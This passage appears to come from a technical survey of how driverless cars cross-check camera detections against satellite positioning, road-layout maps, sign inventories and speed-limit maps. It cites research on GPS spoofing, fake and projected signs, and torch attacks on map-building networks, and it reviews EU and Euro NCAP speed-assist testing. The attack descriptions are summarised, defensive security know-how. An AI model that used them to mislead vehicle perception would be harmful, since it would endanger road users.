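Shen, Luo and colleagues also calculated how far sideways an adaptive attacker could move the car without causing an alarm. The limit is 0.7 m if lane detection is perfect, about enough to touch a lane line. It rises to 1.29 m if the attacker knows exactly when lane detection will make a rare, large error. That is just below the 1.3 m they set as the attacker's target on local roads.

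Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, made a similar comparison in simulators and on nuScenes, adding false offsets to the recorded positions. A neural network learned the normal differences between the camera's lane distance and the map's. When the offsets grew slowly, it detected 90% of the false data, 98% of its alarms were correct, and it responded in 0.6 seconds on average. A cumulative sum on the same data detected 85%, and only 73% of its alarms were correct. LD³ had a perfect score with a cumulative sum, so the result depends on the data, the lane detector and the position given to the check. After an alarm, Chen and Liu's program discards the satellite position and continues with inertial sensors, the camera and the map instead of stopping the car.

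Both checks measure only sideways position. On a straight road, a false position 50 m further along gives the same distance from the lane centre, so neither check can detect it. Signs are spread out along the road, so an attacker would have to shift the car's measured position in that direction to line up a fake sign with a real map entry. A false position exactly one lane to the side also gives the right distance from a lane centre, though a position that drifted there slowly would trigger an alarm on the way.

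The check also needs lane lines, which many junctions lack. Shen, Luo and colleagues consider this a small gap, because only 15 of 1,813 simulated attacks reached their goal where there were no markings, and attackers can't choose where the filter will be weak. Their argument depends on the car having lidar. If it has only satellite positioning, an attacker could falsify its position while it crosses a junction.

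### Recognising manoeuvres from the camera

Aldeen and colleagues compare the car's manoeuvre with the one shown by its satellite track. They use a *vision-language model*, a neural network that processes images and text together. The model receives up to 12 camera images from the past four seconds and a sentence giving the changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It classifies the manoeuvre as driving straight, turning left, turning right or standing still.

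The researchers trained two such models on driving in Tokyo and tested them in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with a different camera and traffic on the other side of the road. Both models recognised about 95% of manoeuvres correctly, compared with 23 to 32% before training. Without the images, they recognised 82 to 86%, so most of the information was in the motion sensor data.

The team then altered the recorded satellite coordinates in three ways.

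| False satellite track | Detected |
|---|---|
| A turn in the wrong direction | 10 of 10 turns |
| Movement while the car is standing still | 20 of 20 four-second windows |
| A frozen position while the car is moving | 53 or 56 of 60 four-second windows, depending on the model |

All of these counts come from falsified data, so they don't show how often the program would raise an alarm on a normal drive. For the last two attacks, the program first compares the satellite speed with the car's own speed, and uses the vision-language model only to confirm a lasting disagreement. In a few cases, the model missed a contradiction that the comparison had already found.

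One run of the model took about half a second on a server with powerful graphics processors. The program cut the average time per window to 65 to 73 milliseconds by running the model on only the 14% of windows in which the sensors suggested a change of manoeuvre. Aldeen and colleagues say that the model is still too large for a car's computer. The program does not cover slow drifts, and they recommend adding lane detection to catch them.

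### When the camera and the receiver check each other

Lane comparison uses the camera to test the satellite position, but the car also uses the satellite position to test the camera's detections. If each check assumes the other source is correct, the reasoning is circular, and a false image and a false position that agree would both pass.

If the car places a detected sign 15 m from the nearest sign on the map, the sign could be fake, the map out of date or the satellite position false. Other landmarks can narrow down the cause. If five mapped poles all appear 15 m too far north, the satellite position is wrong. If four poles match and only the sign doesn't, the fault is in the detection of the sign or in its map entry. PhyScout uses similar reasoning when it tests the whole image separately from a single bounding box.

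The check is sound if the object being tested played no part in calculating the position. A car can confirm its position from lidar or from landmarks it has already passed, then update it using wheel speed and gyroscopes. In the earlier example, a small gyroscope bias added only 17 cm of sideways error in ten seconds, which is negligible next to the camera's distance error. Neither a new sign nor a satellite signal falsified as the sign comes into view can then affect the position the car uses to test the sign.

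The check fails if the car uses the object being checked to correct its position. Rahman and colleagues describe a backup navigation system that could do this. When satellite positioning is unavailable, the system estimates the car's position by dead reckoning. When the camera detects a junction or a large car-park entrance, the system moves that estimate to the nearest such landmark in its database. This kept the average error to 3.4 m on a 1.7-mile (2.7 km) route with the better of two methods. But the researchers assume that the camera identifies landmarks correctly. If the system treated a fake stop sign between two junctions as evidence of a junction, it would move the estimate to the nearest junction on the map, and the sign would then appear to match the map.

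LD³ avoids the simplest form of the problem because its two sources are largely independent. Shen, Luo and colleagues found that lidar position software hardly uses lane markings, so FusionRipper's false position doesn't affect the camera's lane measurement. They acknowledge that this independence ends once an attacker also targets lane detection. LD³ could still stop the car safely when only lane detection was under attack, but they didn't consider simultaneous attacks on both sources, which they think are too difficult at present. Projected lane markings have misled a Tesla, and researchers have falsified satellite positions on real cars, but nobody has shown that the two attacks can be made to agree on a moving car for long enough to matter.

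Aldeen and colleagues first exclude attacks that falsify both the camera image and the satellite position, but then conclude that such an attack would fail. They cite other work in which vision-language models resisted some image attacks. Their own experiments did not test this conclusion, and a model that resists altered images could still be wrong about a projected one.

If the car keeps rejecting signs that don't match its map while its position is in doubt, an attacker with a false satellite signal could make it ignore real stop signs. A safer rule is to leave out the map comparison until another source confirms the position, and to judge signs by their size, depth and motion in the meantime.

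## Using road-layout maps to ask whether an object belongs there

Once a car has a reliable estimate of its position, it can compare what the camera detects with a map of lanes, junctions, verges, crossings, signs and lights. The software can use the map to decide which part of the image to search, to judge whether an object is plausible where it seems to be, or to check whether the map includes the particular sign it has detected.

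### Searching where the map has a traffic light

Only a camera can read the colour of a traffic light, and a single image may contain several lights, including one at a junction further ahead. Apollo, Baidu's driving system, therefore uses a *region of interest*, the part of the image that the detector examines. It takes the coordinates of the light at the next junction from the HD map and uses the car's position to calculate where that light should appear in the image. It then cuts out a rectangle around that point, larger than the light to allow for errors. One neural network finds the lights inside the rectangle and another classifies their colour. If the rectangle contains several lights, Apollo uses the one closest to the predicted point.

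This gives some protection against fakes. A picture of a green light on a billboard elsewhere in the image has no effect, because the detector never examines it. If the detector finds no light in the region, Apollo stops the car, since the map shows there should be one.

The region is only as accurate as the car's estimated position. A sideways position error of *e* metres moves the predicted point by *fe*/*Z* pixels, where *Z* is the distance to the light. Suppose a red light is 26 m ahead and a green light at the next junction is 126 m ahead, both 4 m to the right. In a camera with a focal length *f* of 1,200 pixels, the red light appears 185 pixels to the right of the image centre and the green one 38 pixels. If the estimated position is 3 m too far to the right, the software predicts that the red light will appear at 46 pixels, almost directly above the green light. An error of 3 m along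 the road would move the predicted point by only about 24 pixels.

In *Fooling Perception via Location* (2021), Tang, Shen and Chen tested this on Apollo in a simulator, with a red light at the first junction and a green one at the second. They shifted the satellite position sideways as the car approached and ran each setting five times. With an error of 2 m or less, the red light stayed inside the region and the car stopped. At 3 m, the car ran the red light in every run. Above 4.5 m, both lights were outside the region and the car stopped. When the researchers made the first light green, an error of 5 m caused the car to stop there in every run.

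The simulated car used satellite positioning alone, without the lidar that most driverless cars also use, and the tests covered one road. A lane comparison such as LD³, which raises an alarm at about 0.7 m, should detect a sideways shift of 3 m. Timing also mattered, because a car that steers by a false position soon leaves its lane.

An accurate position also allows a smaller region. At 26 m, a sideways error of 1.5 m moves the predicted point by 69 pixels, and an error of 0.1 m moves it by 5. A larger region is more likely to include a fake light or a real light for another junction. Even with a perfect position, a car that searched only these regions would miss a temporary light at roadworks, because the light has no map entry and therefore no region.

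### Plausible and implausible places

The software can also use a map to judge whether an object it has detected belongs there. It calculates the object's coordinates and checks whether they fall in a lane, on a verge, at a junction or on a motorway. GhostBusters, the camera-only defence, used a network to assess a sign's surroundings from the image. With a map, the software gets similar information and uses the image only for the object's distance and bearing.

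One way to use the place is to adjust the odds that a detection is genuine:

new odds = old odds × (share of genuine objects found in such places) / (share of false detections found in such places)

Suppose 95% of genuine stop signs are close to a junction, but only 30% of false stop-sign detections are. If the odds that a detection is genuine are 20 to 1, they rise to about 63 to 1 near a junction and fall to about 1.4 to 1 elsewhere. An adaptive attacker would put every fake near a junction. Close to 100% of false detections would then be near junctions, and location would barely help the software distinguish genuine signs from fakes.

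The calculation is dangerous when applied to pedestrians. Few real pedestrians are in a motorway lane, so if a driver stepped out of a broken-down car, the formula would lower the odds that the detection is real when braking matters most. The software can safely use a map to be more careful near a crossing, but not to dismiss a pedestrian because there is no crossing nearby.

Height gives a stronger test, because a pedestrian's feet are on the ground wherever the pedestrian is. Lambert and Hays (2021) published maps from the self-driving company Argo AI in *Trust, but Verify* that include ground height at 30 cm intervals. If a billboard 30 m ahead shows a pedestrian whose feet are 3 m above a level road, a camera 1.5 m above the road sees those feet 60 pixels above the horizon. A real person's feet would appear 60 pixels below it. But if the road climbs 3 m over that distance, the same image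 could show a real person. To distinguish the two cases, the software needs both a map of ground height and the camera's pitch. A pictured pedestrian whose feet reach the ground would still pass the test.

Lane markings can also be implausible. The projected markings that guided a Tesla towards oncoming traffic would have crossed the centre line on a road-layout map. New markings at roadworks may cross the old centre line too, so the comparison can't show why the markings differ from the map.

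### Matching a sign to an inventory

A sign inventory is a list of individual signs, each with its coordinates, its type and the direction it faces. To match a detected sign to an entry, the software first has to decide how far from the calculated position to search. A circle is a poor fit, because the errors are larger along the road than across it. The software can instead accept an entry if

(*a* / *σ*ₐ)² + (*c* / *σ*𝒸)² ≤ 9.21

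Here *a* and *c* are the distances between the detected sign and the entry, measured along and across the road, and *σ*ₐ and *σ*𝒸 are the typical errors in those directions. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a genuine sign passes this test 99% of the time. The limit is higher than the 3.841 in the satellite outlier test because this test covers two directions and is set to reject fewer genuine matches.

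For a car with a satellite receiver accurate to about 1.5 m, the typical errors for a sign 60 m ahead were 3.4 m along the road and 1.6 m across it. The search area therefore extends about 10 m forwards and backwards and 5 m to each side. At 20 m, it shrinks to 5.5 m forwards and backwards and 4.6 m to each side, so it is worth repeating the search as the car gets closer.

The software then compares types. A stop sign can't match the entry for a "no entry" sign, even if the positions agree perfectly.

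The direction a sign faces helps to tell apart signs that are close together. A small crossroads may have a stop sign on each corner, and two or more of them may be inside the search area. If the car's heading is 30°, the sign meant for it should face about 210°, back towards the car, while the signs for the side streets face about 120° and 300°. The camera can estimate the angle from the sign's shape, because a sign turned away by an angle *α* looks narrower by a factor of cos *α*. A round sign 45 pixels tall looks about 42 pixels wide when turned by 20°, and 32 pixels wide when turned by 45°. This measurement is rough and doesn't show which way the sign has turned, but it is only needed to distinguish streets that are usually about 90° apart.

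The result of the search is one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | What the software found | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | An entry of the same type, facing the car, inside the search area | The sign is genuine | A fake copies a genuine sign or stands near one of the same type |
| Contradicted | An entry facing the car, but of another type | Someone has replaced the sign, or the camera misread it | Someone has altered or covered the sign |
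| Not listed | No entry facing the car inside the search area | The sign is new or temporary, or the inventory is incomplete | Someone has put up a fake |

Checking the map can catch the full-size printed sign on a post, which passed the tests of size, depth and motion. A fake sign that matches a map entry usually does little harm, unless it is a speed sign with a false number, so the software also has to check the number against the recorded limit.

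If the software lets several detections match the same map entry, it would accept a fake stop sign 4 m from a genuine one. It should match each entry to at most one detection. When both signs are in view, one would then be left over as "not listed", although the matching might not show which sign is fake.

When the inventory lists a sign that the camera doesn't detect, a lorry may be hiding the sign, the road authority may have removed it, or someone may have altered it so that the camera can't recognise it. If the undetected sign is a stop sign and the car has a clear view of its listed position, the safer choice is to prepare to stop.

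"Not listed" is the hardest result to act on. If an inventory lacks 5% of genuine signs, a car that passes 100 genuine signs will find about five of them unlisted, so most unlisted signs will be genuine as long as fakes are rare. The right response also depends on the sign and the road. Slowing down for an unlisted stop sign does little harm on a quiet street, but could cause a crash on a motorway, where a genuine stop sign would be very unusual.

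### Who compiles the inventory

In their 2019 paper on the Mobileye unit, Nassi and colleagues suggested that a navigation app such as Waze, in which drivers report what they see, could map all traffic signs, and that cars could check their detections against the resulting database. They didn't test the idea, and they noted that it needs an internet connection and would be open to cyber-attacks and GNSS spoofing.

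A crowd-built inventory would be much cheaper than a surveyed HD map. But if cars reported signs automatically, a fake sign that fooled their cameras could enter the database, and later checks would then find it listed there. Requiring reports from many cars on different days would keep out a projection that lasts half a second, but not a printed sign that stays up for weeks. Road authorities' own records of installed signs would avoid this problem, as long as nobody tampered with them.

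The same paper proposed putting a QR code on each sign, containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but any car can check it. An attacker could copy a genuine code onto a fake sign, but its coordinates wouldn't match the fake sign's location. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that a false satellite position could make the coordinates seem right.

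The camera would also have trouble reading the code. A code with room for a signature and coordinates needs about 33 squares on each side, so each square of a 30 cm code would be 9 mm wide. In the 1,200-pixel camera's image, a square that size is about half a pixel wide at 20 m. A code reader probably needs at least two pixels per square, which it would get only within about 5.5 m. A car at 50 km/h covers those 5.5 m in 0.4 seconds.

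### Tesla's list of harmless radar echoes

A list of locations can also record what a car should ignore. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that the company's cars would be able to brake for obstacles detected only by radar. The main difficulty was false alarms. To radar, a drinks can with its hollow end facing the car looks like a large obstacle, and an overhead sign or a bridge can seem to be directly in the car's path. If the road dips by 5 m before a bridge with 5 m of clearance, a car approaching the dip is level with the underside of the bridge. Tesla wrote that navigation data and satellite height measurements weren't accurate enough to show whether the car would pass underneath.

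Tesla planned to learn from drivers which objects were harmless. At first, the cars would only record where the radar detected signs, bridges and other stationary objects, note when they would have braked, and compare this with what the driver did. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist", a list of harmless objects by location. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently for objects that weren't on the list. They would brake with full force only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision.

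The Drive, a motoring site, expected the list to help a Tesla distinguish an overhead sign from a lorry crossing the road. Radar measures speed only towards or away from the car, so a crossing lorry can look stationary. The car can use the list to identify the sign, and the lorry stands out because it isn't listed. But a lorry might stop directly under a listed sign, and Tesla's post doesn't explain how the car would tell the two echoes apart.

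Tesla's plan was still more selective than Ford's rule for stationary vehicles, because Tesla's list would have limited the blind spot to particular places. Fortune (2016) also reported that the cars would gather data before the system acted on radar alone, so Tesla intended to measure the false alarm rate first.

A car that ignores its radar can't use a list of harmless radar echoes, and Teslas began ignoring theirs in 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that Andrej Karpathy, the company's AI chief, explained the decision at a computer-vision conference and cited training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video. ArenaEV's *Tesla Vision update rolls out to older models, radar plans are binned* reports that the camera-only software then reached older cars as well.

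The same method could cover places where cameras repeatedly give false alarms, such as near a billboard that shows a stop sign. Each entry would have to describe the false object as well as its location, so that the car didn't ignore a real obstacle there. Shadows would be hard to list because they move with the sun.

### How quickly maps go out of date

Lambert and Hays measured how often streets change, using five months of data from Argo's test cars in six US cities. They divided the cities into 30 m by 30 m squares and counted a square as changed if its lane layout or pedestrian crossings had changed. They included only squares on ordinary city streets, not motorways, that the cars had visited at least five times.

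| City | Squares changed in five months, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

A 10 km route crosses about 333 squares, so a car can meet changes even at these low rates. With a five-month-old map, a car on such a route would pass through about two changed squares in Pittsburgh and would have roughly a one in five chance of meeting any in Palo Alto. Argo updated its maps during the study, and its cars came across a change in about one in every 18,000 squares they entered, or roughly once every 540 km.

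The figures come from 2020 and 2021, and they leave out much of what matters for a sign check. Lambert and Hays excluded temporary changes such as roadworks and closed lanes, and they didn't count changes to traffic signs. They argue that the car's object detector should deal with these. But a map check is supposed to test that detector, so for temporary signs the car has to rely on its measurements of size, depth and motion. Cones and barriers near a sign suggest roadworks, although an attacker could put cones there too.

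A car could try to detect that its map is out of date. Lambert and Hays trained neural networks to judge whether the map still agreed with the camera images. Real changes were rare, so they trained the networks on accurate maps that they had altered artificially, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a cycle lane, and then tested them on real changes. The best network recognised 72% of the changed scenes but wrongly flagged 26% of the unchanged ones. If it checked a correct map every 5 m, it would raise about 50 false alarms per kilometre. Lambert and Hays concluded that it wasn't accurate enough for use in a car.

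They had also given the network an accurate position, which a real car may not have. When they tested the networks on artificial changes like those in the training data, the scores were 10 to 20 percentage points higher. A check for fakes that was trained on simulated changes may also do much worse on real ones. None of the test scenes contained a fake. The network probably couldn't tell a projected lane line from a newly painted one, so it would either miss both or flag both.

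Flagging an outdated map doesn't supply the correct layout. *Mind the map!* (2023) points out that the Argo data record whether a map still fits a scene but do not include an updated map, so researchers can't use them to test whether a program redraws the road correctly.

### Maps that cars draw while driving

Some cars avoid outdated maps by drawing their own. In *online map construction*, a neural network takes images from cameras all around the car and draws the road edges, lane dividers and crossings as seen from above. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that have adopted the method. Such a map is always current, but it isn't an independent reference for the camera because it comes from the same images.

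Lou and colleagues found that these networks tend to draw symmetric roads. They tested a widely used one, MapTR, on 100 nuScenes scenes in which one edge of the road turned away and the other stayed fairly straight, as at a fork. With no interference, MapTR drew about a third of them as symmetric (the paper gives both 31 and 35). Another network, VectorMapNet, drew 60 as symmetric. Only about 20% of the scenes in the training data were asymmetric, which may partly explain the tendency.

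The researchers then simulated a bright torch or a printed board at the roadside, placed to make the network draw a false road. When they tried to hide a turn, the share of scenes in which the planning software couldn't find a route to a destination rose from 27% to 44%. When they tried to make a turn seem to start too early, the share of planned paths that crossed the real road edge rose from 10% to 27% with the torch and 21% with the board. Choosing the best of several random torch positions raised that share to 22%, so much of the torch's effect came from glare alone.

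The researchers repeated the tests with a real car at eight places on closed roads. The torch hid the turn at all eight places and the board hid it at seven, although MapTR had already missed the turn at one of them without interference. Making the turn seem to start early was harder, and worked at three places with the torch and two with the board. The researchers ran MapTR on images taken at a chosen point on each approach, so these tests show that the map was wrong but not that the car would have left the road. The effect also fades once the car has passed the torch or board.

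*TwinIR* (2026) reports that interference from a single point can fail because the network uses the unaffected edge to keep the road's original shape. It proposes interfering from two points at once, invisibly to people. Lou and colleagues' high success rate at eight places may therefore not hold on other roads.

Shadows and wet patches can have a similar effect. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues used an image generator to search for realistic changes to a road surface that would mislead MapTR. With full access to the network, they reduced the number of road edges it detected by 57.7%, from about 8.1 to 3.4 per scene. In attacks meant to create false edges, they added an average of 1.9 per scene, and the planned path stopped short or swerved in 33% of scenes.

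These results come from generated images and one mapping network. The researchers also chalked the main shapes of two patterns on a private road. One made a real lane divider disappear from the map, and the other added a false crossing. They present this as a demonstration that such errors can happen, not as a measure of how often they would.

MapTR also made mistakes on unaltered images, missing at least one road edge or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 samples, though most of the errors were too small to matter. In the 50 samples with the most missed lines, the planned path crossed a real road edge 24% of the time. An incorrect map therefore doesn't prove that someone has interfered with the road.

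A torch at the roadside can't change a stored map, so if that map shows a fork and the new one shows a straight road, the car can slow down and look again. Lidar also helps, but the interference still had some effect when Lou and colleagues tested a network that combined it with cameras. Retraining MapTR on 2,471 asymmetric scenes reduced the share of unreachable destinations under attack by up to 11 percentage points, but the share of unsafe paths by no more than 3.

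Companies can also combine the maps that many cars draw into one shared map, and Lou and colleagues warn that a false map could then mislead every car that uses it. Combining maps from different days would help against a torch that someone sets up for an hour, but much less against the bias towards symmetric roads, because cars that use the same network would tend to misdraw the same fork.

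## Using speed-limit maps to test a sign the camera has read

A fake speed sign can match an entry in a sign inventory and still show a false number. To test the number, the car needs a second source for the legal limit, usually a speed-limit map. A sign that contradicts the map may be fake or newer than the map, and the car has to choose a speed before it knows which.

### How a car works out the limit

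The camera supplies a limit only when the car passes a sign with a number on it. The software must keep that limit until something ends it, such as another number, an "end of limit" sign, the edge of a town or, in some countries, the next junction. A car that turns into a side road may travel some distance before it passes a sign. Until then, the software uses the car's position to find the stretch of road on the map and looks up the limit for its direction of travel.

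If neither source has a number, the car uses the country's general limits, which depend on the type of road. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lists signs and the limits they stand for. For a passenger car in Belgium, it gives 50 km/h in towns, 90 km/h outside them and 120 km/h on motorways. Some Belgian limits vary by region, so a car that knows its region may use 30 km/h in towns and 70 km/h outside them where those apply.

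Some signs change the limit without showing the new one. A sign that ends a 70 km/h limit returns the car to the general limit, which the software can't determine without the type of road. A fake "end of limit" sign therefore shows no new limit to compare with the map. On a 30 km/h street in a Belgian town, such a sign could raise the car's limit to 50 km/h.

A sign and a map can also show different limits when both are right. The limit on a street may be 30 km/h during school hours and 50 km/h at other times. The EU regulation doesn't require a car to account for the time of day or the weather, and a car that can't do so has to assume the most common conditions.

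### Four policies for a conflict

The camera might read 90 km/h where the map gives 30 km/h, as the map would have done for the sign projected in the 2019 Mobileye experiment. Or the camera might read 30 km/h at real roadworks where the map still gives the usual 90 km/h. The table shows the limit that each policy would adopt in each case.

| Policy | Camera 90, map 30, fake sign | Camera 30, map 90, real roadworks |
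|---|---|---|
| Sign wins | 90 km/h, wrong | 30 km/h, right |
| Map wins | 30 km/h, right | 90 km/h, wrong |
| Lower value wins | 30 km/h, right | 30 km/h, right |
| Ask the driver | Right if the driver knows the street | Right if the driver saw the sign |

Both wrong results are dangerous. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 m to stop from 30 km/h and about 70 m from 90 km/h.

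"Lower value wins" gives the right limit in both cases, but only because the fake sign shows a higher limit than the map and the genuine sign shows a lower one. The rule prevents a fake sign from making the car drive faster than the map allows. However, if someone puts a fake 30 km/h sign on a 90 km/h road, the car still slows to 30 km/h in fast traffic. The car also stays at 30 km/h if the road authority has raised the limit from 30 to 90 km/h and the map is out of date.

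"Map wins" protects against both kinds of fake as long as the map is correct. It also makes the car's estimated position more important, because an attacker who shifts that position from a side street to a parallel main road changes the limit the car uses without touching a sign.

The "ask the driver" policy works only in a car that has a driver. Even then, the car needs a provisional limit while the driver decides, so it has to use one of the other policies anyway. A driver who knows the street will spot a false 90 km/h sign, but a visitor may not, and a driver who was looking in the mirror may have missed the roadworks sign.

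A car could also accept a lower limit from a sign immediately, but accept a higher one only after a second source confirms it, such as a matching sign on the other side of the road. If the higher limit is genuine, waiting for confirmation would only make the car drive too slowly for a short time. Someone could still get past a check for a matching sign by putting up two fake ones.

### What the EU rules require

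The EU has required *intelligent speed assistance* in every new car since 2024. The system works out the current limit and displays it, then either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car's speed down. A 2021 regulation sets out what the system must do and how authorities test it.

The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the map and the sign different roles. Recital 14 describes a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps as the state of the art. Recital 4 states that a real sign with a number on it "should always take precedence" over any other information in the car. Together, they describe a car that uses the map to fill the gaps between signs, not to test the signs. This policy is right at roadworks, but it also gives a counterfeit sign precedence over the map if the camera takes the sign for a real one. Recital 6 acknowledges that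 signs may be vandalised or manipulated, but says the driver is always responsible for keeping to the limit.

The binding requirements are in Annex I, which doesn't repeat the precedence rule, but one of its tests has much the same effect. Testers put up at least three different speed signs, whose positions must not be in the car's map when the test starts. If the test is on a public road, the signs must also differ from the ones that normally stand there. The car has to display each number no later than two seconds after passing the sign. The test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks.

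A car that rejected every sign its map contradicted would fail this test. It could not tell a tester's sign from a good counterfeit, because both are solid, full-size and missing from the map. A car that used the lower value whenever the sign and map disagreed would probably pass on a public road, because the test car has to be going faster than the number on the sign, which gives testers good reason to choose low numbers. But it would still breach the annex wherever an authority had raised a limit, because the system must recognise all signs that show a number.

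The annex leaves more room for checks that don't use a map. It requires the car to recognise a sign only if it has the standard size and design and the car has an unobstructed view of it for at least one second. A car could therefore ignore a 16 cm sign, or one that appears for half a second, and still comply. The two-second allowance also helps, since the car can measure a sign's size throughout the approach before it has to display the number.

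A second test measures accuracy on an ordinary drive:

accuracy = (distance driven with the correct limit / total distance) × 100%

The car must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the whole route and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, roads outside towns, and motorways and similar fast roads. The route is normally 400 km long, with at least a quarter of it on each type and at least 15% in darkness. The limit can be wrong for up to 40 km, so a fake sign that misled the car for 1 km would lower its score by only 0.25 percentage points.

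Testers can agree to leave an error out of the score if the car reads a stationary sign that doesn't apply but looks very realistic. The European Commission evidently expected realistic false signs to mislead some cars, but the accuracy test gives manufacturers little reason to prevent this.

The map may also be too coarse or too old to check signs reliably. According to recital 12, the map may need to contain only the coordinates of urban and non-urban areas and of the main expressways and motorways. Such a map gives the general limit for the whole town, so it would contradict every genuine 30 km/h sign in a town with a general limit of 50 km/h. It could still cast doubt on a 90 km/h sign there. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years after the car was made. After that they may charge, so an older car is more likely to have an outdated map.

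The effect of a wrong limit depends on what the car does with it. With a false 90 km/h limit on a 30 km/h street, a warning system stays silent when it should sound, but it doesn't make the car go faster. With a false 30 km/h limit on a 90 km/h road, a system that uses sound starts to beep after about three seconds and must stop beeping within another five. If the system controls the speed instead, it may slow the car at up to 3 m/s². Slowing from 90 to 30 km/h at that rate takes 5.6 seconds, during which a car 50 m behind that kept its speed would get 46 m closer. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder.

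### Accuracy at the points where the limit changes

Thatcham Research, a UK vehicle-testing organisation, tested three cars on real roads. Its engineers drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks, covering a little over 4,500 miles (7,200 km). *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reported the results in a trade magazine on 29 June 2026, and Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the figures for all three cars.

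| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, by changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The distance column uses the EU's method, and all three cars passed the 90% mark. For the other column, the engineers checked whether the car showed the right speed each time the limit changed. They ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

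The share of the distance with the right limit can differ widely from the share of limit changes that are right, because a wrong limit often lasts for only a short stretch. Suppose a 100 km route has 20 changes of limit and the car gets five of them wrong, each for 400 m. The limit is then right for 98% of the distance but at only 75% of the changes. The second figure is more relevant to checking signs, because signs stand where the limit changes.

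All three cars sometimes displayed limits that aren't legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani told Awan that systems should filter out any number that isn't a recognised limit in the country. This filter needs a short list of legal limits but no map, and it would rarely reject a genuine sign. But it wouldn't catch a fake sign that shows a legal limit, such as 90 km/h in Belgium.

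A car that uses both a camera and a map can still get speed limits wrong. Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, reports that the hybrid MG ZS combines map limits with camera readings. It lists "None" under system updates for the car, so an old map may be part of the reason for the MG's errors, although the published results don't give a cause. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and also had trouble with LED signs. So neither the map nor the camera is more reliable everywhere.

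The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph (16 km/h) too high or too low. The BMW made the fewest errors, but they were much larger. The test used only one car of each model, all driven in the UK, so the results are weak evidence about cars in general. Autocar reports that Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars.

### How Euro NCAP scores the displayed limit

Euro NCAP now uses both kinds of measure. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), in its July version, defines two scores:

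distance score = distance with the correct limit displayed / total distance

event score = correctly identified events / total events

An event is normally a change in the legal limit or in the number on the car's display. The display is correct if it changes within two seconds before or after the legal limit does. The protocol also counts ignoring a sign for snow or for another type of vehicle as a correct event.

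False readings lower the event score because every change on the display counts as an event, even if the legal limit stays the same. If a car gets 85 of 100 real changes right but also reads five signs that don't apply, its score is 85/105, or 81%, instead of 85%. In the EU's accuracy test, the same five readings would count against the car only for as long as the false number stayed on the display.

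The route is at least 2,000 km long and crosses three to five countries, and testers drive at least a tenth of it after sunset. They record the true limit with the equipment described in Euro NCAP's *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026). One camera films the road ahead and another films the dashboard, while a corrected satellite receiver with inertial sensors tracks the car's position. A lidar on the roof records the surroundings.

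A car earns two points if its distance score is above 80%, and two more if its event score meets a threshold written as "80 -10%", which probably means 70%. An earlier draft from Euro NCAP (2024) set the event threshold at 80%, and What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes the pass mark as 80% with a 10% tolerance. If the threshold is 70%, the MG's 74.3% would have passed, though Thatcham used a different method and different roads. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90%, which only the BMW reached among the three cars.

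The four points are a small part of the 40 available for driver assistance, so a car can lose them and still get five stars. In results published on 2 September, Euro NCAP (2026) gave the AION UT five stars with a speed-limit accuracy of 68%, although What Car? wrote that only cars scoring at least 80%, with the tolerance, could do so. In the announcement, Euro NCAP didn't say which of the two scores the 68% was.

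What Car? also describes a demonstration drive with five cars over a much shorter route. The Volvo EX90 showed the correct limit for 80% of the distance and got 76% of the changes in the limit right. The Kia EV3 did best on changes, with 87%. Euro NCAP stressed that the figures from this drive don't represent the cars' real performance.

The protocol gives up to eight points for adaptive cruise control that takes its speed from the displayed limit, and five for a limiter that only stops the car from exceeding it. The manufacturer decides whether the driver has to confirm each new speed. Without confirmation, a car that accepted a fake 90 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street would accelerate if the road ahead was clear. At a gentle 1.5 m/s², it would reach 90 km/h after 11 seconds and 185 m. Asking for confirmation only when the limit rises would prevent this with fewer prompts than confirming every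 change.

### False alarms if the map can reject signs

Thatcham and Euro NCAP both compare the true limit with the number on the display, which the car may have taken from the camera or the map, so neither measures the map alone. Any estimate of how often a map would wrongly reject a genuine sign has to consider both kinds of error.

Suppose the camera misreads 3% of genuine signs and the map has the wrong value for 7% of them. If the errors are independent, both sources are right for 0.97 × 0.93 = 90.2% of signs. They disagree on nearly all of the other 9.8%, and a car that rejected every sign that the map contradicted would raise a false alarm each time. If the car always displayed the camera's reading, the display would be wrong for only 3% of signs. Conflicts can therefore be much more common than display errors.

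The measured error rates can also overestimate how often a map would reject a genuine sign. In some cases, the car probably showed the wrong limit because its camera never detected the sign, and the map can't reject a sign that the camera has missed. The published figures don't separate these cases from misread signs, so they give only a rough estimate.

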